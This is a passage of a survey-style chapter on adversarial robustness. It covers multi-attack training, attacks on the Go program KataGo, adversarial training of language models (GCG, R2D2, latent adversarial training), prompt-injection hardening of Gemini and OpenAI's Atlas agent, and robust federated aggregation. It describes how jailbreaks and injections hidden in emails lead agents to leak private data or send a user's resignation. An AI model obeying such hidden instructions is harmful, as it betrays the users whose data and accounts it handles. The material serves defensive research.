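Training a robust model is expensive, but the defender does it only once per model. Robustness has to be measured repeatedly for as long as the model is in use, because attackers may turn to a kind of change that the training didn't cover, incoming data may drift away from the training data, and later training can alter how the model responds to attacks. An update can therefore make a model less robust. For example, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76% against one language model, 2.72% against the next and 8.19% against a later point release.

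### Attacks that the training left out

Adversarial training lowers the loss on changes within the training budget but gives no guarantee about others. Patches and rotations lie far outside the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. A sticker covering five by five pixels changes at most 75 of a small picture's 3,072 colour values, but it can turn a black pixel white, which is about 32 times the permitted change. Rotating a picture can change pixels just as much where dark areas meet bright ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, cite norm-limited attacks and rotations as a classic conflict, in which increasing robustness to one reduces robustness to the other.

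Robustness doesn't carry over fully between norms either. Wang and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes). Its robust accuracy averaged 31.1% across the three. Networks of this type usually score about 46% under L∞ attacks, so the average for the other two norms would be only about 24%. This fits the rankings of Scionis and colleagues, whose best model under L∞ came no higher than 13th under any other norm.

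The same network averaged 35.9% under 18 other attacks, including simulated fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. That average is poor evidence of how well its robustness transfers, because the researchers tuned the strength of these attacks so that the network would score between 20% and 60% on most of them.

### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every attack the defender expects. Worst-case training runs all the attacks on each picture and trains on whichever altered version has the highest loss. Average training trains on all the altered versions and averages their losses. Worst-case training is closer to what a defender needs, because the average loss can be low even when one attack usually succeeds.

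Both methods are slow because they run every attack at every update. By the earlier count, a training step with ten-step PGD takes as much compute as 23 forward passes. Averaging over 21 such attacks would take as much as 483 forward passes. Worst-case training would take slightly less, because the weight update uses only one version of each picture.

Using one attack per update takes less compute. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards are unknown. In their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, the reward for each attack combines how quickly the loss under that attack has been falling with an estimate of how training on it affects the losses under other attacks. Suppose the loss under blur has fallen since blur was last used, and training has used L∞ three times and fog once in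 that time. The estimate gives L∞ three-quarters of the credit and fog a quarter, although fog might have caused the whole fall. The method favours attacks with high rewards but adds a bonus for those it has rarely used.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods by giving the L∞-trained network ten more epochs of training on all 21 attacks. In the table, the three norms count for half of average robust accuracy, and the other 18 attacks count for the other half. The times are averages over three datasets.

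| Further training on CIFAR-10 | Attacks per update | Clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.9% | 33.5% | – |
| Random choice | 1 | 84.6% | 51.4% | 40 minutes |
| Bandit choice | 1 | 85.3% | 51.8% | 40 minutes |
| Average of all attacks | 21 | 84.6% | 51.5% | 13.1 hours |
| PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients | 21 | 84.4% | 52.1% | 13.3 hours |

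Using one attack at a time took about 95% less time and reduced accuracy very little. Most of the benefit came from sampling itself, since the bandit beat random choice by only 0.4 points, about one standard deviation between runs. Its lead was clearer on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, at 1.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with the three norms alone, random choice did slightly better. The accuracy figures are averages over attacks, so accuracy would be lower against someone who picks the most damaging attack for each picture.

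Training against new attacks also reduces robustness to old ones. As Wang and colleagues added more of the 18 other attacks to the training, overall average robustness rose, but robustness to the three norms slowly declined. Weighting each norm attack 12 times as heavily as each of the others, rather than equally, raised accuracy under the norms from 50.4% to 53.2% but lowered it under the other attacks from 53.0% to 49.2%.

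### How later training can undo robustness

Wang and colleagues also trained the L∞-robust network on one attack at a time, for three epochs each, and measured robust accuracy before and after. Training on L∞ attacks raised accuracy under L2 attacks by 7.7 points. Training on L2 attacks lowered accuracy under L∞ attacks by 10.5 points. The changes for all pairs of attacks, including the gains on the attack used in training, add up to a net loss.

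A short round of training can do real damage, but a longer or gentler one might do less. Training on one of the attacks even made the network more vulnerable to that attack, which the researchers put down to instability in the first few epochs.

Their explanation is that the parameters move too far. For two attacks, they estimate the change in average loss when training on the second moves the parameters by a distance d:

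change in average loss ≲ −g · d · cos ψ + ½ · λ · d²

Here g is the size of the average loss's gradient, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient for the second attack alone, and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. The first term is the benefit and the second is the damage, which grows with the square of the distance d. Within this approximation, the average loss is sure to fall if d is less than 2g · cos ψ / λ. For example, if g is 1, λ is 10 and ψ is 60 degrees, any move shorter than 0.1 lowers the average loss. At 84 degrees the limit is about 0.02, and beyond 90 degrees even a tiny move raises the average loss.

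The same reasoning applies to a company that fine-tunes a robust model on ordinary pictures for a new task. Nothing in that training rewards robustness, so the safest course is to include the old attacks in the fine-tuning and test the model's robustness again afterwards.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defender can repeat the process until no attacks are left. They used KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. An attacker in Go can play legal moves that lead to a position the program misjudges, but can't alter pixels. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had introduced an attack that lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it otherwise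 plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

Robustness should be easy to achieve in Go, because the attacker has few legal moves, KataGo plays far better than any person, and good play doesn't inherently conflict with robust play. Tseng and colleagues let attackers query KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. They tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence, which adds hand-made cyclic positions to the training games. After a year of this, KataGo reliably beat the original adversary. But a newly trained cyclic attacker won 65% of its games, and another new attacker won 91% by tricking KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. The developer then added positions from both attackers. Within months their win rates had fallen to 3% and 0%, but another cyclic attacker won 75%.

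The second defence was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on games, 18% of them against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier ones. The attacker from the ninth round still won most of its games against the final version of KataGo.

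The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The researchers suspected that the blindness to large rings might come from the way a convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but a cyclic attack also beat it.

The win rates depend on how many visits, or steps of look-ahead search, KataGo uses. It plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

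| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
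| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Iterated training gave KataGo partial protection, since the separately trained attacker almost always lost when KataGo searched further. It also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and the original network won 66% of its games against the final one. KataGo had to learn each variant of the cyclic attack separately, even though the variants look much the same to people and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all.

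Whether attack or defence took more compute depends on what one counts. Tseng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-days, each a day's work by one Nvidia V100 processor. They stress that the ninth-round attacker used only 26% as much compute as the network it beat. But that network's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for teaching the original KataGo to play Go, as well as the compute used for the earlier attackers. Over the nine rounds, the defensive training took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A defender who already has a strong program can therefore fix a known weakness with little compute, but needs much more to find the next weakness before an attacker does.

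In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the old attack's probability of success from 70.4% to 23.9% in 24 games supplied by the original adversary's developers. The vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues lost only 2.5% of its games to the same adversary at 512 visits, but a newly trained adversary then beat it, so resistance to an old attack is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

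### Data that keep changing

Network traffic changes as people connect new devices and use them differently. Online learning adapts to these changes by updating a model after every record. Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) combined online learning with adversarial training in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, using one public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices.

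The five learners tested were all based on decision trees. The adversarially trained version of each one predicts a record's label, trains on the record, searches for an altered copy that fools the updated model, and trains on that copy too. The search makes up to three queries per feature, so a record with 15 features could need 45 extra queries. The search is repeated for each new record for as long as traffic continues.

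The attacks were black-box. Each changed feature cost one unit, and a cost budget limited how many features the attacker could change. The two most robust learners gave these results when the budget was large enough to change every feature:

| Learner | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | Ordinary | 99.6% | 83.4% |
| Leveraging Bagging | Adversarial | 99.3% | 98.5% |
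| Streaming Random Patches | Ordinary | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Streaming Random Patches | Adversarial | 99.3% | 98.5% |

The attack was much weaker than its budget suggests, because it never altered more than one feature. The search kept a change only if that change caused an error by itself, and then stopped, so accuracy was the same whether the attacker was allowed to change a tenth of the features or all of them. Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that this plateau reflects a limited search rather than proven resilience. They also tested the attacks on records the models had been trained on, and did not check that the altered records were still valid traffic.

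When data changes over time, accuracy on each record as it first arrives matters more. The adversarially trained versions of both learners had lower and less steady accuracy on this measure than the ordinary versions. Adversarial training may have made them worse at adapting to changes in the traffic, which is the purpose of online learning.

### When does the attacker have the advantage?

A defender has to get every allowed input right because an attacker needs only one that fails. With a budget of 8/255, each of a small picture's 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 levels, which gives up to about 10^3,780 allowed versions of the picture, too many to test. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes a resulting cycle in which each new defence prompts new attacks through routes it doesn't cover. The attacker also usually moves after the defender has committed to a model.

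The attacker's advantage is greatest when failed attempts have no consequences. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, but a 10% chance in ten. Limiting queries therefore helps if the limit is tight, since recent attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A limit does little against an attacker who has a copy of the model or a good substitute, because they can make their failed attempts on it in private.

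Attacks that need more computation also narrow the gap. Attacking one picture with PGD takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train the model, but each new Go attacker took hundreds of GPU-days. When Tseng and colleagues quadrupled KataGo's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, the separately trained attacker needed slightly more than four times as much compute to succeed. But the defender has to run the extra search on every move, and an attacker can reuse a trained adversary in every game until the network changes.

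A defender who can observe attacks and respond quickly is better placed than one who releases a model and leaves it alone. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the model while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. Certificates remove the attacker's advantage within their perturbation budget, but an attacker can still exceed that budget. Defenders can also limit the harm a fooled model can do. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on language-model agents, the most robust defences restricted where the inputs to an agent's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

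## Does adversarial training work for language models?

Adversarial training makes language models much harder to attack, and it seems to reduce ordinary performance less than it does in image classifiers. But in developers' own tests, attackers who adapt to the trained model still succeed at high rates.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PGD's small steps can make a pixel slightly brighter, but they don't produce valid text because an attacker can only swap one token for another. Trying every possibility is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token endings to a prompt.

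The budget is also harder to define. Changing every pixel slightly usually doesn't change what a picture shows, but no simple norm measures whether two texts mean the same thing. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and preserve it. Researchers often limit how many tokens the attacker may add and where, then check separately that the correct answer hasn't changed.

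Unlike an image classifier, which only outputs labels, a fooled language model can also take wrong actions. For example, one with access to an email account can forward private messages to a stranger.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attacks on language models differ in who supplies the malicious text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls an attack a direct prompt injection if the user supplies the text. A jailbreak is a direct injection meant to bypass the model's safety mechanisms, for example to obtain instructions for a burglary. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the model reads during a task for someone else.

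Jailbreaks and adversarial perturbations are both evasion attacks, because they use a chosen input to get a wrong output from a model that has already been trained. But a jailbreak's attacker can write the whole prompt, so there may be no original input to stay close to.

An indirect injection is more like a sticker on a road sign, since the attacker controls only part of what the model sees. The attacker doesn't know the user's private data and may not know exactly what the user will ask, so the hidden text has to work in many situations. These attacks can work because current models don't reliably separate instructions from data. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't fix this, because "forward this email" is an acceptable instruction when it comes from the user.

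### Training on adversarial text

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is a standard way to search for adversarial text. Against a chatbot, it tries to make the model begin its reply with a target string, such as the first words of a helpful answer to a harmful request. The attacker adds some arbitrary tokens to the prompt, then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the added tokens.
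2. Use the gradient to list promising replacements for each token.
3. Run the model on a random sample of these replacements, often 128 of them, and keep the one that works best.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one. This step also makes GCG slow. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters takes 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100.

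Their training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves time by reusing old attacks, an idea they took from "free" adversarial training for images. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks and repeats this loop:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
2. Compute an "away" loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives the target string.
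3. Compute a "toward" loss, −log q, where q is the probability of a fixed refusal.
4. Add the usual loss on ordinary conversations, which keeps the model useful, and update the parameters to lower the total.
5. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

For example, the away loss is 2.3 when the model gives the target string a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 when that probability is 0.1.

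The full run of 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Creating the same 4,000 attacks from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. This gap doesn't measure the effect of R2D2, because the two models have different base models. Zephyr 7B is a better comparison because it shares a base model and much of its training code with the R2D2 model. The R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr to every attack tested, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite the request.

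On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scored 6.5. The researchers say this preserves general performance, which slightly overstates the result. An MT-Bench score is also weak evidence of how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Most of the cost of R2D2 comes from searching through tokens. But a language model immediately converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and every layer then computes new lists, called activations. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations at a chosen layer. A typical LAT step runs as follows:

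1. Run a training example through the model as far as the chosen layer.
2. Add a small random change to the activations there, for instance those of the last 20 tokens.
3. Improve this change with about eight steps of PGD, within an L2 budget.
4. Compute the loss with and without the change, and update the parameters to lower the sum.

The altered activations needn't correspond to any text an attacker could write, so training on them may target impossible attacks and still miss some possible ones.

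*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on classifiers built from language models and proposes a form of LAT that needs less compute. This version freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the activations at one layer. The correction has at most about 0.02% as many parameters as the model. The attacks are computed on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed.

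The table gives their results for deciding whether film reviews are positive or negative. Operations are in trillions per training example of 512 tokens.

| Training method | Operations, Qwen-2.5-3B | GCG success, Qwen-2.5-3B | Operations, Llama-3.1-8B | GCG success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99% | – | 97% |
| R2D2 | 331 | 35% | 3,750 | 58% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 76 | 35% | 185 | 8% |
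| LAT (activations) | 66 | 10% | 167 | 2% |
| Low-rank LAT | 39 | 26% | 140 | 15% |

By the same count, ordinary training takes about 9 trillion operations per example for the Qwen model and 23 trillion for the Llama model. CAT and LAT therefore use seven to eight times as many operations as ordinary training, close to the ratio for ten-step PGD on images.

R2D2 takes five times as much compute as LAT on the Qwen model but 22 times as much on the Llama model. The Llama figure looks unusually high. The researchers trained that model in smaller batches, which spread the compute for the attacks over half as many training examples, but this explains only a factor of two. On a third model, Pythia-1.4B, the ratio was just under six, so five or six is a safer estimate.

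LAT used less compute than R2D2 and was more robust on film reviews, but it was not more robust on every task. When the Pythia model had to check whether two passwords matched, GCG succeeded 88% of the time after LAT and 4% after R2D2. He and colleagues point out that these prompts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens are a large change. Training on real adversarial text evidently still has advantages when the attack is large compared with the prompt.

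These success rates come from 100 examples per test and only ten rounds of GCG, so a longer attack could raise them or change the ranking of the methods.

### Does a larger model help?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models from two families. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers turned them into classifiers for up to six tasks:

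- detecting spam
- judging film reviews
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- finding the longer of two words

The experiments also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of the prompt. Attack success was the share of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong.

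Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Larger chat models refused more reliably under attack, but they had already received safety training.

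Other evidence suggests that model size alone is not a dependable defence. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within six families of chat models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the unaltered data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more computation.

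Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas accuracy on unaltered images fell. Presumably a model can learn to ignore ten strange tokens at the end of a prompt without losing anything it uses to classify normal text.

The robustness carried over to some attacks that the models had not trained on. Models of all sizes became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds tokens at the end. Larger models coped better than small ones when GCG placed its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text. But when GCG placed them at the beginning, no spam classifier of any size reliably stayed robust.

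### The race between attack and defence

More computation helps both attackers and defenders. For Pythia models on the spam task, an attack on one message succeeded about half the time using a millionth of the computation used for pretraining (the model's original training). Adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation cut the success rate to less than 10%. That is as much computation as ten such attacks, but the defender trains the model once, while the attacker has to run a new attack for every message.

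Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, the compute the attacker needed grew more slowly than the compute the defender used. If, for example, it grew with the square root of the defender's compute, a defender who used four times as much would only double what the attacker needed, and an attacker who also used four times as much would succeed more often than before.

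Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, very large adversarially trained models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from classifiers with fewer than 12 billion parameters, all facing one kind of attack. The defender also has to run slow GCG searches, so a method that needs less compute, such as LAT, might improve the balance.

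Canale's single-author preprint, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), uses the public data from these experiments to examine how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes, which makes it harder to choose a method because it gives a pleasing answer. The main analysis covers eight Pythia spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters and measures the computation needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy.

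The computation needed to defend a model grew roughly as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computation. All the Pythia models saw the same amount of text in pretraining, so their pretraining computation grows in direct proportion to N. Defence therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The estimated exponent was also below one on the three other tasks that Canale analysed, though on the word-length task the estimate was too uncertain to establish that the true exponent is below one.

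The biggest weakness is that the training procedure changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, while the largest trained for five rounds against attacks that strengthened quickly. Canale acknowledges that this probably inflated the costs of small models and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models did share a procedure, but their exponent could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87, a range too wide to show whether it is positive or negative. There were also only two training runs per size.

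The result is consistent with the attackers' advantage that Howe and colleagues found, because Canale held the attack at 128 rounds of GCG and varied the model, while Howe and colleagues held the model fixed and let both sides use more compute. Canale also found that models trained on random added tokens instead of GCG never reached the 10% target against GCG, whatever their size.

### Hardening Gemini

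Shi and colleagues report one of the most detailed tests of adversarial training in a commercial model. In their tests, a user asks Gemini to do a routine task, such as summarising emails, one of which contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the user's private data to the attacker.

Three automated attacks generated the hidden text. TAP and Actor Critic produced readable language, and Beam Search produced strings of random tokens. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no special defences, at least one of them succeeded on more than 70% of test cases in every setting. A highly effective piece of hidden text cost less than $10 to create.

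The researchers used the same attacks to make training data for Gemini 2.5:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. Run the automated attacks and insert thousands of successful hidden instructions into the conversations.
3. Generate a safe reply to each by adding a warning to the prompt. Keep the reply only if it carries out the user's request and ignores the attacker's.
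4. Fine-tune the model to give the safe replies.

They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour and doesn't need the written replies. Then they ran new attacks against the finished model, with a passport number as the private data. The training data included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar results measure how well the training carried over to a new tool.

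| Function and attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points, which the paper incorrectly calls a reduction of about 47%. The average overstates the defence's effectiveness, because a real attacker can choose the best attack. With TAP, that attacker's success rate fell by almost half for the email function but hardly at all for the calendar function.

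Adversarial training seems to have stopped nearly all attacks that look like gibberish, but readable instructions remained effective. Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Shi and colleagues found that models that are better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, and they suspect this offset some of the benefit of training. The figures apply to the model alone, without the extra safeguards in Google's products.

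When the researchers tried 1,799 old prompts containing hidden text written for Gemini 2.0, the success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only these old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem more widely in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They broke most of the twelve published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one.

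Shi and colleagues say the training caused no noticeable loss of general ability. Their main evidence is that the model matched other leading models on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Those votes don't measure how often an agent fails to act on something in an email when it should.

Adversarial training worked better alongside another defence. Warning the model, after it had read the untrusted data, not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5. The warning accounted for most of the reduction, since training alone left the rate at 94.6%. Its drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share their information with someone they trust.

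### Hardening Atlas

OpenAI described a similar programme in December 2025 for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This attacker tests an injection in a simulator, then uses the browser agent's reasoning and actions to revise it before trying again. In OpenAI's example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

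OpenAI then trained the agent against the successful attacks and released the new version to Atlas users. The programme lets the company look for weaknesses before outsiders find them, and repeat the training as new attacks appear. But OpenAI published no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. The company said that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

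## Does robust aggregation of model updates stop evasion?

Robust aggregation does not stop evasion on its own. Even if the server removed every malicious update, it would only recover the model that the honest clients would have trained by themselves, and an attacker could still evade that model. Robust aggregation helps against evasion only when the clients use adversarial training, because it makes that training harder for malicious clients to undo.

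### Four ways to combine updates

Suppose five clients each send a value for one parameter. The honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and a malicious one sends −20. The plain average is −3.14, so the parameter moves far in the wrong direction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a client that knows the other updates can make any weighted sum of the updates equal whatever value it chooses.

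The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately:

g_k = median(x¹_k, x²_k, …, xⁿ_k)

Here xⁱ_k is the value that client i sends for parameter k, and n is the number of clients. In the example, the median is 1.0.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean removes a fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) defines it as

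g_k = (1 / ((1 − 2β)n)) · Σ x, summed over the values that remain

With β at one fifth, the server drops −20 and 1.3. The other three values average 1.0.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most f clients are bad and gives each update V_i a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to V_i

Krum then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With five clients and f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05 each, 1.3 scores 0.13 and −20 scores about 878, so Krum also returns 1.0.

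Krum scores each update only against its near neighbours because two bad clients could exploit a score that covered all the updates. One would send an extreme value, such as −1,000, and the other would send the average of all six values, about −199. That average has the smallest sum of squared distances to the whole set, so the server would choose it.

Krum is weaker when a model has many parameters. Suppose two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, so the distance between them is 10. A malicious client could send an update close to the honest average but with one parameter shifted by 5. This update would be only about 8.7 from each honest update, so Krum would probably select it, even though the shift is 500 times the typical difference in one parameter.

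*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) addresses this problem with a rule called Bulyan, which has two steps:

1. Apply Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, average the n − 4f selected values closest to their median.

The second step removes the shifted parameter that got past Krum. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so the five in the example are too few. With seven clients, one of them bad, it would select five updates and average three values for each parameter.

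| Rule | Condition on the number of bad clients, f | Most bad clients among 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | f < n/2 | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | f ≤ βn, with β < 1/2 | 25 |
| Krum | 2f + 2 < n | 24 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 ≤ n | 12 |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) presents a slightly modified version of Krum that tolerates bad clients as long as they make up less than half of all clients.

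Tolerating bad clients does not mean cancelling their influence. In the example, the honest clients' average is 1.075, and all three rules miss it slightly. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses how large such errors are. If m clients hold k examples each and a fraction α of the clients are bad, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

α/√k + 1/√(km)

The median adds a term of 1/k to the trimmed mean's two terms, but needs weaker assumptions about the data. Adding clients shrinks only the term that contains m. Ignoring constants, with 100 clients, 25 examples each and a tenth of the clients bad, the trimmed mean's two terms are 0.02 each. The median's extra term is 0.04, which doubles the total.

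### Why a perfectly aggregated model can still be evaded

Guarantees for these rules concern the honest clients' training loss. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a training method resilient if it reaches a point where the honest clients' average loss is nearly flat, despite the bad clients. This definition leaves open what the loss measures. If the honest clients train on unaltered pictures, robust aggregation protects a model that has learned nothing about attacks. If they train on pictures altered by PGD, it protects an adversarially trained model. (The proof assumes a smooth loss, which the worst-case loss of a neural network usually isn't, so the guarantee carries over only loosely.)

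In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023), forty honest clients trained a CIFAR-10 model with plain averaging and no adversarial training. The model classified 85.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0.6% after a PGD attack.

Research on robust aggregation mostly tests threats other than evasion. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with ten robust aggregation rules, and the attacks it describes all corrupt training data or updates rather than altering inputs to the finished model.

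### Adversarial training across many clients

In federated adversarial training, each client attacks its own training pictures using its copy of the model, trains on the altered pictures and sends the server an update. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, made what they believed was the first study of this combination. They divided each dataset equally among 51 clients, all of whom took part in every round. Half the pictures in each batch were adversarial. The researchers compared the results with adversarial training in one place:

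| Test set | Robust accuracy, centralised | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, centralised | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

Robust accuracy fell by 11 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the other losses were 5 points or less. These conditions are unusually favourable, since real clients hold different amounts and kinds of data and many are offline at any given time.

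Zizzo and colleagues also tried a more realistic dataset, with handwritten characters from 3,500 people and only three clients per round. Training failed to converge when half or all of the pictures were adversarial. It converged when clients began with 10% adversarial pictures and switched to 80% after 200 rounds. The resulting model had 33.69% robust and 72.28% clean accuracy, compared with 37.21% and 82.11% for centralised adversarial training. Without adversarial training, federated learning gave 82.61% clean accuracy and no robustness.

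The training recipe was fragile. Switching to a different share of adversarial images could lower robust accuracy to 27.68%, and switching later slowed convergence considerably. A stronger PGD attack, with more steps and 40 random starts, cut robust accuracy on this dataset by a further 10–20%. The researchers could not explain this drop.

### Bad updates that look normal

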